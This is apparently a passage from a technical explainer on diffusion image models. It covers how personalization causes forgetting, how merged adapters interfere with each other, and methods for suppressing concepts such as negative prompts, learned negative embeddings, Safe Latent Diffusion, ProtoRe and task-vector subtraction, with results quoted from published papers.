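To test what the models still knew, Laria and colleagues used them as classifiers. They added noise to a labelled photograph and had the model predict the noise once for each possible label. The label with the smallest error counts as the model's answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the ten models, and the largest fall for any single class in percentage points:

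| Image collection | Original model | After DreamBooth | Largest fall for one class | DreamBooth with drift correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (common objects) | 81.6 | 75.9 | 32.4 | 81.0 |
| Pets | 86.9 | 82.6 | 36.4 | 86.6 |
| Food | 71.1 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 69.1 |
| Flowers | 50.0 | 46.6 | 64.0 | 49.3 |
| Aircraft | 23.4 | 19.4 | 58.0 | 21.4 |

The averages fell by a few points, but the drops for individual classes were much larger. Some models misclassified vacuum cleaners as microwaves, drills or laptops. Training fewer matrices helped only a little. Custom Diffusion scored 80.0% on CIFAR10, but its 65.3% on food was slightly below DreamBooth's score.

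The extra class pictures partly protect unrelated concepts. Without them, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell to 63.2%. It was 76.1% with 50 pictures and only 77.1% with 2,000. Laria and colleagues propose drift correction, which adds a loss term that trains the altered network to reproduce the original network's noise prediction for the class pictures. This restored most of the lost accuracy and left the likeness of the new concept about the same, but accuracy on the worst-affected flower class still fell by 42 points.

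DreamBooth training also shifted the colours of generated images. On an index of colour differences, two batches from the original model differed by 0.11, while batches from the original and DreamBooth models differed by 0.56. The background colour of the training photographs affected the colours in pictures of unrelated subjects.

The study did not test plain LoRA, but it did test SVDiff and BOFT, two other methods that train only a small set of numbers. Their colour drift was 0.87 and 0.57, so training few numbers does not guarantee a small side effect. LoRA probably causes some drift too, but how much is unknown. DreamBooth caused similar shifts in the newer models Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Sana. Several erasure methods also did so in Stable Diffusion, which shows that removing a concept can affect the rest of the model.

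There is still no standard way to measure this kind of forgetting, according to *Continual Concept Personalization in Diffusion Models via Residual-Space Adaptation* (2026). The paper proposes comparing sets of generated and reference images for each concept that a user has taught the model. Such a score would show whether the model can still generate the user's dog after learning a teapot, but it would miss forgetting of concepts the user didn't teach, such as vacuum cleaners.

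### What happens when adapters are added together

Suppose a user has one adapter for a dog and another for a cat, trained separately, and wants both animals in one picture. The simplest approach is to add both changes to the original weights. Writing ΔW for a whole adapter, including its scale, the output for an input x from the dog's prompt is

(W₀ + ΔW_dog + ΔW_cat) x = (W₀ + ΔW_dog) x + ΔW_cat x

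The first term on the right is what the dog's adapter would give on its own. The second is interference from the cat's adapter, which *Orthogonal Adaptation for Modular Customization of Diffusion Models* (2023) calls crosstalk. Crosstalk is worst for similar concepts, such as two people's faces, because their adapters tend to make similar changes. According to *SeqLoRA* (2026), it usually can't be zero for every input, because the inputs for one concept point in too many directions. An adapter that removes a concept also adds a term to the sum, so it can interfere with any other adapter the user has loaded.

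Many users combine adapters with a weighted average instead of a plain sum. With n adapters at equal weight, each has only 1/n of its trained strength, and the crosstalk remains. Gu and colleagues measured the effect with rank-4 adapters. For real people, likeness fell from 0.761 to 0.555 after merging. Prompting the original model with the general word for the subject gives 0.471, so merging lost about 70% of the likeness the adapters had added. For objects, likeness fell from 0.864 to 0.778, against a baseline of 0.721. P+ embeddings lost no likeness because they don't change the weights.

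One proposed remedy is to make the adapters' directions perpendicular. *Orthogonal Adaptation* fills the matrix applied to the input (A in the formula above) with directions drawn at random from a shared set of perpendicular directions, then freezes it, so two adapters rarely respond to the same directions. In its results, which Lupaşcu and colleagues quote, a recognition program matched 68.3% of faces to the right person before ordinary DreamBooth LoRAs were merged and 9.8% afterward. With perpendicular adapters, the share barely changed, from 74.0% to 74.5%.

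This success did not carry over to Qwen-Image-Edit, a newer model. Lupaşcu and colleagues confirmed that independently trained adapters overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.106, about five times the level for random adapters. But when they merged three perpendicular adapters, the share of matched faces fell from 0.929 to zero. The drop to zero overstates the failure, because the average similarity was 0.29 and a match required 0.32. In a fuller test at rank 64, averaged over many random starts, perpendicular adapters scored 0.36 and ordinary ones 0.43. Changing the rank didn't solve the problem either.

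Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*. Their method guarantees perpendicular outputs, but the concepts still did not separate cleanly, probably because perpendicular changes in one layer feed into the same later layers, which can mix them again. Lupaşcu and colleagues suspect that faces blend because every adapter acts on the whole picture instead of only its own part.

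Other remedies require more computation. Gu and colleagues solve for a merged matrix that gives nearly the same outputs as each adapter on that adapter's own inputs. With their improved adapters, this reduced the average loss of likeness from 0.094 to 0.025, but merging takes about 15 minutes. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes combining a subject adapter and a style adapter by tuning a separate mixing weight for each in every layer. *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting* (2026) covers methods that leave the weights unmerged and combine the adapters' noise predictions at every step.

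Lupaşcu and colleagues avoid crosstalk by loading only one adapter at a time. They start from a scene with placeholder figures and replace each figure in a separate pass, using that subject's adapter. In Qwen-Image-Edit, the share of matched faces was 0.861, compared with 0.961 for subjects generated alone. A picture with three subjects takes 132 seconds on an H200 graphics processor, and the method has trouble with subjects that touch or partly hide each other.

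## Steering away from a concept with a learned negative embedding

A learned embedding can steer a model away from a concept without changing the model's weights. The user puts the embedding in the negative prompt, and the program subtracts the resulting prediction. Embeddings meant for this use are called negative embeddings, and the hosting platform Civitai has released some for safety. How much a negative embedding can suppress depends first on how guidance combines the model's predictions.

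### The negative prompt in the guidance formula

A negative prompt takes the place of the empty text in classifier-free guidance:

e = e(neg) + s · [e(prompt) − e(neg)]

The same formula can also start from the plain prediction for the prompt:

e = e(prompt) + (s − 1) · [e(prompt) − e(neg)]

Suppose the prompt is "a beach" and the negative prompt is "parasol". Suppose also that the latent has only two numbers, one that tracks beaches and one that tracks parasols. (In a real latent, no single number stands for an object.) The prediction for the empty text is (0, 0). The prediction for the prompt is (1.0, 0.6), because many photographs of beaches include parasols. Without a negative prompt, guidance at s = 7.5 returns (7.5, 4.5), a strong push toward both. If the prediction for "parasol" is (0.2, 0.8), the result is

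e = (0.2, 0.8) + 7.5 · (0.8, −0.2) = (6.2, −0.7)

The parasol number is now negative, so the program pushes the picture away from parasols. The beach number has also fallen, because the prediction for "parasol" contains a little beach. The parasol number won't always turn negative. If the negative prediction had 0.65 for parasols instead of 0.8, the result would be about 0.28, which would still push the picture slightly toward parasols.

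At s = 1 the second term of the rearranged formula is zero, and a negative prompt has no effect, however good it is. This matters for fast models that run without guidance. The second term is also zero, at any guidance scale, if the prompt and the negative prompt lead to the same prediction. Someone who asks for the Eiffel Tower with "the Eiffel Tower" as the negative prompt gets the plain prediction, which still draws the tower, though with the looser hold that prompts have without guidance. Negative prompts are therefore better suited to things that turn up uninvited than to things the user asks for. (One erasure method trains the model's weights to imitate this kind of subtraction.)

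### When a negative prompt takes effect

The formula applies at every step, but the negative prompt's effect changes between steps. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the cross-attention weights of Stable Diffusion 2 as it generated images in 30 steps. When the prompt for a picture of a woman included "glasses", the attention for that word focused on her face within the first four steps. When "glasses" was in the negative prompt instead, this didn't happen until the eighth step. The network makes the two predictions separately from the same latent, and they are combined only in the subtraction. The negative prompt doesn't mention a woman, so its attention can't focus on where glasses would go until a face has begun to appear in the latent.

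Over ten pairs of prompts, attention to an unwanted object, measured against the most closely related word in the prompt, peaked at about step 5. For adjectives such as "ugly", it levelled off at about step 10, once there was an object for them to describe. Ban and colleagues think that an object disappears because the two predictions cancel where it is forming. In one picture, the negative prompt attended to a potted plant between steps 4 and 7, and the plant disappeared. In another, it reached the plant only at step 8, when the plant was nearly complete, and only the details changed.

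A negative prompt can also produce the object it is meant to suppress. When the researchers used "glasses" as the negative prompt for only the first three steps, glasses appeared in a picture that otherwise had none. Their explanation is that subtracting an object's features from a blank area leaves a pattern in the shape of the object, much as adding them would. The prediction for the prompt then starts to complete this pattern. The negative prompt counteracts this tendency while it is active, but the tendency persists after the negative prompt is removed because successive predictions are very similar. Simulations with five pairs of prompts showed the expected shift in the prediction for the prompt.

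Ban and colleagues therefore proposed using the negative prompt only in steps 5 to 15, to avoid disturbing the early layout. They generated pictures from 1,000 captions in each of six collections, had the vision-language model GPT-4V name an object in each picture, and generated the picture again with that object in the negative prompt. GPT-4V judged that a negative prompt at all steps removed the object in 63% of cases, and the shorter window did so in 54%. Human judges put the rates at 80% and 65%. (The results table's caption swaps these two columns, but the table's ratios fit only this reading.) In 83% of comparisons, GPT-4V found the picture from the shorter window closer to the original. The shorter window thus changed the picture less but removed the object less often, and even the full negative prompt often left the object in place.

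### From written words to learned ones

Negative prompts became popular with the release of Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Old tricks such as adding the name of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski stopped working with the model's new text encoder, but negative prompts worked very well. Max Woolf's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results* (2022) tried them on prompts such as "cyberpunk forest by Salvador Dali", with "trees, green" as the negative prompt, and also combined them with textual inversion.

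Woolf trained an embedding for a new token, "wrong", and released it as *Wrong Embedding for Stable Diffusion 2.0*. Users put "in the style of" and the token in the negative prompt to get better pictures. The idea and the training method came from "bad_prompt", an embedding by a user called Nerfgun3. In 2023, Woolf applied the idea to SDXL with a low-rank adapter. According to *I Made Stable Diffusion XL Smarter by Finetuning It*, he trained it on heavily distorted images captioned "wrong", hoping the word would then work as a negative prompt.

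"Bad image" is a looser concept than an object. Photographs of a teapot all show the teapot, so textual inversion has something definite to learn. Bad images may have extra fingers, blurred faces or garish colours, and may share only the way they were produced. Success is also easier to achieve with bad images, since any change that people like counts, even a shift in colour, whereas an embedding meant to suppress a teapot fails if the teapot still appears. The popularity of embeddings like "wrong" is therefore weak evidence that a negative embedding can keep a particular object out.

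Textual inversion also trains an embedding to reproduce the example images, not for subtraction, so subtracting the model's prediction for that embedding may not have the opposite effect.

### ReNeg: training the embedding in its place

*ReNeg* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a negative embedding inside the guidance formula. Instead of example images, it uses a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that scores a picture for a given prompt. The embedding lies in the output space of the text encoder, so it replaces the entire encoded empty text rather than a single token in it. Training starts from that encoded empty text.

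In each round, Stable Diffusion 1.5 begins to draw a picture for one of 10,000 prompts, with guidance and the current negative embedding. The program stops at a randomly chosen late step, because the reward model can't judge very noisy images, and estimates the finished latent in a single jump:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − σₜe) / αₜ

This is the mixing formula from training, solved for the clean latent, with the guided prediction e in place of the true noise. The reward model scores the resulting image, and gradient descent changes only the negative embedding to raise the score. To save computation, the gradient passes back only through the last jump. Training ran for 4,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step.

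A second version adjusts the embedding to each prompt with up to ten more training steps, since "cartoonish", for example, might be a good negative prompt for a photograph but not for a cartoon. The table compares both versions with a hand-written negative prompt assembled from popular suggestions. Higher is better in every column.

| Negative prompt, SD 1.5 | HPSv2.1, photos | HPSv2.1, paintings | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
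|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.62 | 24.65 | 18.40 | 5.23 |
| Hand-written | 27.01 | 26.39 | 19.14 | 5.26 |
| ReNeg, one for all prompts | 29.27 | 32.00 | 19.90 | 5.45 |
| ReNeg, adjusted to each prompt | 30.00 | 32.83 | 19.97 | 5.50 |

ReNeg uses HPSv2.1 as its reward model during training, which partly explains the large gains in the first two columns. PickScore and the aesthetic score come from other models. On PickScore, the learned embedding improved on the written negative prompt by about as much as the written prompt improved on using no negative prompt.

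The embedding worked without retraining in other models that use the same text encoder, including two that generate video. In ZeroScope, one of the video models, it raised the aesthetic score from 49.9 to 58.7, compared with 53.1 for the written prompt, but made the motion slightly less smooth. When Li and colleagues used the embedding as an ordinary prompt, Stable Diffusion drew muted pictures with no recognisable content, so a good negative embedding evidently doesn't have to depict anything a person could name.

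ReNeg measured how much people would like the pictures, but didn't check whether a named concept was gone from them. Its training method could in principle use a parasol detector as the reward model, but the paper doesn't try this.

### Safe Latent Diffusion: a third prediction

If an operator fills the negative prompt with things to suppress, users can no longer use it for their own purposes. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, leave it free by adding a third noise prediction, e(target), for a text that describes the unwanted content:

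e = e(empty) + s · [e(prompt) − e(empty) − γ]

γ = μ · [e(target) − e(empty)]

The weight μ is set separately for each number in the latent. It is zero wherever e(prompt) exceeds e(target) by at least a small threshold. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a maximum of 1.

In the beach example, with a threshold of 0.01, the prompt's prediction exceeds the one for "parasol" by 0.8 in the beach number, so μ is zero there. In the parasol number it is 0.2 lower, and at the method's usual strengths μ reaches 1. The correction γ is then (0, 0.8), and the result is 7.5 · (1.0, −0.2) = (7.5, −1.5). Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the beach number untouched, whereas the negative prompt lowered it to 6.2, and it pushes the parasol number further down than the negative prompt did. The rule is oddly asymmetric. If the two predictions for the parasol number had been −0.6 and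 −0.8, the mirror image of this case, the difference would have been positive and μ would have been zero.

The method can also wait for a number of warm-up steps before it intervenes, so that the layout can form first. A momentum term strengthens corrections that keep pointing in the same direction. Schramowski and colleagues defined four settings, from Weak to Max, and tested them on 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion and that tend to produce violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing images. A word filter would have been little use here, since only 1.5% of the prompts were themselves toxic. The description of unwanted content was a list of 20 terms. Two classifiers judged ten images per prompt:

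| Setting | Warm-up steps | Share of images flagged | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | 0.39 | 14.43 |
| Negative prompt | – | 0.18 | not given |
| Weak | 15 | 0.29 | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.19 | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.13 | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 0.09 | 18.76 |

A plain negative prompt did about as well as the Medium setting, so the paper's statement that negative prompts suppress less is true only of the Strong and Max settings. The better argument for Safe Latent Diffusion is that an operator can choose how far to depart from the original picture. The 9% still flagged at Max may be mostly false alarms, since Schramowski and colleagues put the classifiers' false-positive rate at about that level. FID rose with each setting, which indicates less realistic images, but people in a user study judged the images equal or better in quality about 63% of the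 time.

Safe Latent Diffusion normally steers away from a concept described in text, but it can use a learned embedding instead. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared the two approaches in versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had already undergone concept erasure. Such a model may no longer respond to the words for a concept but still be able to draw it, in which case steering away from those words achieves little. The researchers ran textual inversion on each erased model, which took about 15 minutes, using unwanted images from the original model. They then steered away from the learned embedding.

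Adding Safe Latent Diffusion with written terms to a moderately erased model left the share of images free of sexual content at 71.6%. Using the learned embedding instead of written terms raised the share to 99.0%, but the images' similarity to the original model's output fell from 0.744 to 0.630.

Part of this advantage comes from steering harder. On violent content, a lightly erased model with the learned embedding produced acceptable images 76.0% of the time, at a similarity of 0.788. A more heavily erased model with written terms did about as well, with 76.0% at 0.784. At stronger settings, the learned embedding did better, with 88.0% at 0.693 against 77.3% at 0.639. An embedding learned from one erased model also worked in versions with more or less erasure. The method requires a collection of images of the thing to suppress, which is a serious obstacle for some kinds of content. Shin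 and colleagues didn't report the same comparison for the original, unerased model, where written terms should work better.

### ProtoRe: subtracting inside the attention layers

Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts both subtract whole noise predictions. ProtoRe, the method Dong, Guo and colleagues present in *Towards Test-Time Refusals via Concept Negation*, subtracts earlier, in the cross-attention layers. It first builds a prototype, a vector that represents the target concept. The prototype for a single object is the encoded name. For a broad category, ProtoRe encodes many prompts collected from social media and takes the centre of the resulting cluster.

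At each cross-attention layer, the picture's queries then attend once to the prompt, which gives the usual output A, and once to the prototype, which gives an output Â. The layer passes on

A* = A − σ · Â

where σ sets the strength. Because the attention weights in Â depend on the location, the subtraction should be strongest where the target is forming.

Dong and colleagues tested this in the hardest situation for a negative prompt, in which the user asks for the target by name. They chose ten easily recognised classes, such as golf balls and churches, and generated 500 images of each from "an image of a" and the class name. An image classifier then tried to recognise the target. The comparison included ESD, an erasure method that changes the model's weights. Lower is better:

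| Method | Target recognised, all ten classes (%) | Cassette player | Golf ball | Church |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 83.8 | 13.0 | 90.2 | 98.0 |
| "Without" and the class name in the prompt | 82.9 | 11.6 | 86.8 | 98.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 53.0 | 0.4 | 81.8 | 62.8 |
| Negative prompt | 25.6 | 3.4 | 17.6 | 83.0 |
| ESD | 12.6 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 54.2 |
| ProtoRe | 9.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 85.2 |

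Writing "without" in the prompt was almost useless. The negative prompt worked better than we might expect from the cancellation argument, perhaps because many objects become unrecognisable once guidance has no effect. About a quarter of the images still showed the target, rising to 83% when the target was a church.

Churches raise ProtoRe's average, which would be about 1% without them. Dong and colleagues explain that a church fills most of the picture and that their default strength is too low to move the whole image away from it in 50 steps. A higher σ removed more. After ProtoRe suppressed one class, the classifier recognised the other nine in 74.3% of their images on average, compared with 83.8% for the unmodified model and 63.2% for ESD. Suppressing the tench, a fish, caused the largest loss, reducing recognition of the other classes to 56.6%. Dong and colleagues didn't measure this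 side effect for negative prompts, so the table doesn't show which method better balances removing the target with preserving other classes.

As with negative prompts, the result depends on when steering begins. The picture kept its structure when ProtoRe started at step 10, but the whole image changed when it acted in the first steps. Broad categories such as violence are harder to suppress than objects, because prompts about them vary so much that their average may not represent any of them well.

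### Editing the prompt's own embedding

Another approach removes the target concept from the encoded prompt and leaves guidance unchanged. *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (Li, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2024) starts from the prompt "a man without glasses", for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 usually draws a man with glasses. In 1,000 images, an object detector gave glasses a score of 0.819 out of 1. The score was only 0.122 for "a face without glasses", so the model's failure to follow "without" is only part of the problem. Many training pictures of men show glasses that the captions don't mention.

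Deleting the word's vector from the encoded prompt doesn't remove the concept from the picture. Setting the vector for "glasses" to zero left the glasses in place, as did zeroing only the padding after the prompt. Zeroing both removed the glasses but also changed the rest of the picture. The padding positions come last and draw on all the earlier ones, so each contains a summary of the whole prompt, including the glasses.

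The method therefore stacks the vectors for "glasses" and for the padding into one matrix and splits it into independent components with a singular value decomposition. Each component has a size σ, and the method assumes that the largest ones carry what the vectors have in common, which is mostly the target. It replaces each size with

σ̂ = σ · e^(−σ)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A component of size 5 shrinks to 0.03, while one of size 0.1 only drops to 0.09. During the first 20 drawing steps, the program then adjusts the encoded prompt further. It moves the attention weights for "glasses" away from where they were and keeps those for the other words in place.

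In images generated from 100 everyday captions, the detection score for the object being removed fell from 0.451 to 0.132. A negative prompt lowered it almost as much, to 0.141. The difference was much larger for cars, which scored 0.664 without suppression, 0.513 with a negative prompt and 0.042 with the edited embedding. The shrinking step alone had little effect. Most of the gain came from the adjustments made during image generation, which add about half a minute per image.

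This method changes the vector for the target's name, so that name must be in the prompt. But other words can also make the model draw the target. Koh, Hong and colleagues (2025) use Charlie Chaplin as their main example in *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content*. Given the prompt "a photo of Charlie Chaplin", Stable Diffusion almost always draws a moustache, and the cross-attention weights for his name are high on his upper lip. The model's representation of his name includes the moustache. Putting "mustache" in the negative prompt subtracts a general prediction for moustaches, but his name still steers the image toward his particular moustache at every step.

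Koh and colleagues encode the word "mustache" and call the result the delta vector, δ. They then add an extra copy of the name to the encoded prompt and change it in opposite directions for the two matrices of cross-attention:

key from: e(name) + a · δ

value from: e(name) − b · δ

Here e(name) is the encoded name, and a and b are positive numbers. Adding δ to the copy's key gives the copy more attention than the original name at the upper lip. Because δ is also subtracted from its value, the copy contributes Chaplin's face with less moustache there. The value matrix is linear, so subtracting δ before applying the matrix is the same as subtracting the moustache's value afterward. The original name keeps most of the attention elsewhere on the face.

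Both changes are necessary. With only the key changed, a detector's score for the target was 0.049, with only the value changed it was 0.037, and with both it was 0.012. In the main test, the researchers used ten prompts that nearly always bring something with them, such as a bed with a pillow, and generated 100 images for each:

| Method | Detection score for the target | Users' preference (%) |
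|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.314 | – |
| Negative prompt | 0.265 | 4.5 |
| Li and colleagues (edited embedding) | 0.389 | 1.4 |
| Inst-Inpaint (a separately trained removal model) | 0.220 | 1.9 |
| Delta vector | 0.113 | 86.5 |

The earlier embedding method did worse than no suppression, probably because it had to name the target in a "without" phrase, which introduced a pillow into a prompt that had not mentioned one. The test was small, and its ten prompts were chosen for their entanglement, which favours a method designed for such cases. Still, the negative prompt had only a small effect, from 0.314 to 0.265, which shows that general subtraction achieves little against something the prompt itself implies.

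The same problem occurs in models that have learned a subject from a few photographs. If a dog wore glasses in all of them, the encoded word "glasses" removes the glasses less precisely, probably because DreamBooth training also weakened the general concept. Koh and colleagues instead learned δ from a photograph of the subject with the glasses marked. 73% of users preferred the results with the learned vector to those with the encoded word, and the learned vector kept the dog's identity better.

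### Checking the picture while the model draws it

None of these methods looks at the emerging picture to see whether the target is actually there. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, add this check. At a drawing step, the program estimates the finished image in one jump, as ReNeg does in training, and a separate model gives it a score g that is higher the less it shows of the target. The program then changes the encoded prompt c in the direction that raises the score, and makes its noise prediction with the new version:

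c ← c + ρ · ∇g

where ∇g is the gradient of the score with respect to c, and ρ sets the size of the change. For an object, g can come from a detector. For Van Gogh's style, Na and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well the image matched the word "art" and subtracted how well it matched the artist's name. The program can skip the update when the picture already scores well enough.

The vision-language model GPT-4o then checked the images for the styles of five artists, with 20 prompts per artist. It recognised Van Gogh's style in every image from Stable Diffusion 1.4, in 60% with Safe Latent Diffusion and in 30% with the new method. Recognition of the other four artists' styles fell from 89% to 85% with the new method and to 81% with Safe Latent Diffusion. When the target was Kelly McKernan, a living artist, the new method reduced recognition of McKernan's style from 90% to 10% and of the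 other artists' styles from 71% to 65%. With only 20 prompts per target, each image accounts for five percentage points of the target's recognition rate.

On ordinary captions, with the method set to suppress nudity, FID improved slightly from 23.22 to 22.00, while a negative prompt worsened it to 24.83. Both reduced how well the images matched their captions by a similar amount. The method's main drawback is memory use, because it computes gradients through the image network while generating each image. Memory use rose from 8 to 45 gigabytes for a batch of four images, or to 23 gigabytes at lower precision. At full precision, generation took 1.5 to 3 times as long, depending on the settings.

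Because the method changes the prompt rather than the guidance formula, it isn't limited to models with a separate empty-text prediction. Na and colleagues tried it on prompts designed to produce violent images. The table gives the share of acceptable images and, for the strongest setting, the similarity to the model's original output:

| Model | Acceptable, unmodified (%) | Acceptable, strongest setting (%) | Similarity to original |
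|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 4 | 77 | 0.80 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 12 | 68 | 0.57 |
| Flux | 11 | 70 | 0.60 |
| LCM (a few-step model) | 2 | 80 | 0.48 |

The LCM result is notable because negative prompts are least useful in few-step models, but LCM's images also changed the most. In all four models, at least a fifth of the images still failed the test.

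## Turning concept learning into removal by reversing its sign

Negative prompts and the other steering methods don't change the model's weights, so they work only while the program applies them. Changing the weights makes suppression part of the model. One quick way to do this is to reverse something that teaches the model a concept. For example, a user can train an adapter that helps the model draw the Eiffel Tower and then subtract it from the weights, or run the training in reverse so that each step makes the model worse at drawing the tower.

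### Subtracting an adapter

Subtracting a low-rank adapter, the product of the matrices B and A, from a weight matrix W₀ gives

W = W₀ − a · BA

where a is a positive number that sets the strength and includes the adapter's own scaling constant. In most image programs, loading the adapter at a negative strength does this. Someone who edits the file instead must flip the sign of only one of the two matrices, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*. Flipping both changes nothing, because (−B)(−A) = BA.

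The idea comes from experiments on whole models. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as

τ = θ(tuned) − θ(original)

where θ lists all the model's weights, before and after fine-tuning on some task. Adding τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it moves the weights the same distance the other way, in the hope of damaging the skill that fine-tuning improved and little else.

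They tried this on CLIP, which can also classify pictures. For each of eight tasks, such as recognising cars or traffic signs, they fine-tuned the model and subtracted a multiple of the resulting change. They then measured accuracy on that task and on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. These are the results for the largest model:

| Version of CLIP | Accuracy on the target tasks (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
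|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the target task | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random change to the weights | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Trained backward on the target task | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The random change did as much harm on ImageNet as the subtraction but hardly affected the target tasks, so the task vector's direction matters.

Adapters did even better on text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained an adapter on toxic internet comments and subtracted it from GPT-2, an early language model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 5.8% to 0.1%, while perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.44 to 16.67. Subtracting half of the weight change produced by full fine-tuning left 2.0% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 16.94. The researchers suspect that an adapter disrupts other abilities less because it changes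 fewer parameters.

### What subtraction takes for granted

Subtracting a learned adapter does not remove a concept cleanly, because an image model does not respond linearly to changes in its weights and the adapter contains more than the target concept.

Because of the softmax in the attention layers, reversing an adapter's sign does not produce an equal and opposite effect. Suppose a location in the picture gives 90% of its attention to "Eiffel Tower". If the adapter raises the phrase's pre-softmax score by 2, the share rises to 98.5%, which makes little difference. If it lowers the score by 2, the share drops to 55%. An adapter's effect at positive strength is therefore a poor guide to its effect at negative strength, and the user has to find a suitable value by trial.

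Setting the subtraction strength high to be safe is a bad idea. *Platonic Task Arithmetic (2026)* tested different strengths in image classifiers, using task vectors carried over from other models. At half strength, subtraction lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the target task and 1.7 points on ImageNet. Full strength lowered it by another 12.2 points on the target and another 5.0 on ImageNet. Beyond full strength, accuracy on the target and on other tasks fell together, so further increases only made the model worse.

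Subtracting an adapter can also suppress other things it learned along with the concept. Suppose all the training photographs of the Eiffel Tower show it at dusk, and the adapter adds 0.8 to a number that tracks the tower, 0.5 to one for dusk and 0.4 to one for iron lattice. Reversing the adapter's sign subtracts all three amounts, so pictures of a harbour may turn out too bright, and Tokyo Tower may lose its lattice. A loaded adapter acts on every prompt, so these side effects can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower.

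An adapter may also contain little of a concept that the model already knows. The original model draws the Eiffel Tower well, so if the training captions name it, the adapter mostly learns what is peculiar to the photographs, such as their light and camera angle. Subtracting that adapter could remove the dusk lighting but leave the model still able to draw the tower.

Theoretical results also suggest that overlap can be a problem. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing? (2025)* proves that, for a simplified transformer and simple yes-or-no tasks, subtraction can remove one task while preserving others that are irrelevant to it or contradict it. This guarantee doesn't cover related concepts, which are the hardest to protect. Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors of different tasks were usually close to perpendicular, but those of similar tasks, such as two kinds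 of digit recognition, overlapped more.

One remedy is to subtract the difference between two adapters, so that whatever they share cancels. Zhang and colleagues did this with Alpaca-LoRA, an adapter that makes a language model follow instructions. They trained a copy of it further on toxic conversations, then subtracted only what the extra training had changed. The share of toxic replies to instructions that invited them fell from 20% to 6%, while the helpfulness score for ordinary instructions fell from 7.87 to 7.63 out of 10. For the Eiffel Tower, the second adapter could be trained on photographs of other Paris buildings at dusk.

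*Erasing Without Collateral Damage (2026)* removes shared parts with a formula and needs no adapter. It works on the values that cross-attention passes to the picture. If t is the target's value vector and the M rows of a matrix K are the value vectors of concepts to keep, the method subtracts along the direction

d = (KᵀK/M + γI)⁻¹ t

where I is the identity matrix and γ is a small constant. Take t = (1, 1), where the first number is specific to the Eiffel Tower and the second stands for lattice towers in general, and let every kept concept be (0, 1). With γ = 0.1, the direction becomes (10, 0.91). The shared part now has only a eleventh of the weight of the specific part, whereas plain subtraction would weight them equally.

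### Concept Sliders: training on a contrast

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, build the contrast into training. Their adapters control an attribute, such as age, and a user can turn them up or down like a slider. Training requires three descriptions: a general one, c, such as "person", and two opposites, c₊ and c₋, such as "old person" and "young person". The frozen original model makes a noise prediction for each, and these combine into a training target:

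e* = e(c) + η · [e(c₊) − e(c₋)]

η sets the strength. Training adjusts the adapter until the model predicts e* when given only "person". Both opposites describe a person, so what they share cancels, and the adapter mainly learns what separates old from young. At positive strength the adapter makes people older, and at negative strength it makes them younger.

Some unwanted changes survive this cancellation. The model may associate old age with a particular gender or ethnicity, so the slider changes those as well. To counter this, Gandikota and colleagues name the attributes to preserve, add each one to both opposites, and sum the differences:

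e* = e(c) + η · Σₚ [e(c₊, p) − e(c₋, p)]

Here p ranges over the preserved attributes. The age slider was tested on 2,500 images, with and without its main components. The change toward old age is measured as a difference in CLIP scores, and LPIPS measures the visual difference between a picture and the original.

| Age slider | Change toward old age | LPIPS | Images with changed race or gender (%) |
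|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.93 | 0.06 | 10 |
| Without preserved attributes | 3.39 | 0.17 | 36 |
| Without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 19 |

Both components help, though one picture in ten still changed in an unwanted way. The visual distance is low partly because the program runs the first steps with the original model, which fixes the layout, before switching on the slider's adapter.

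For attributes that are hard to put into words, the researchers use pairs of pictures. To make a slider for eye size, they train the adapter at negative strength on the picture with small eyes and at positive strength on the one with large eyes. The slider increased eye area by 175%, close to the 184% difference in the training pairs, with an LPIPS of 0.06. Textual inversion increased it by 81%, with an LPIPS of 0.21, because it memorised the people in the pictures as well as their eyes.

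This kind of training also makes the effect of reversing the sign somewhat more predictable, since the adapter is trained at both positive and negative strengths. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext (2026)* applies a similar idea to a newer image-editing model. It trains one small adapter with matching positive and negative passes, so that changing the sign turns the lights in a scene on or off.

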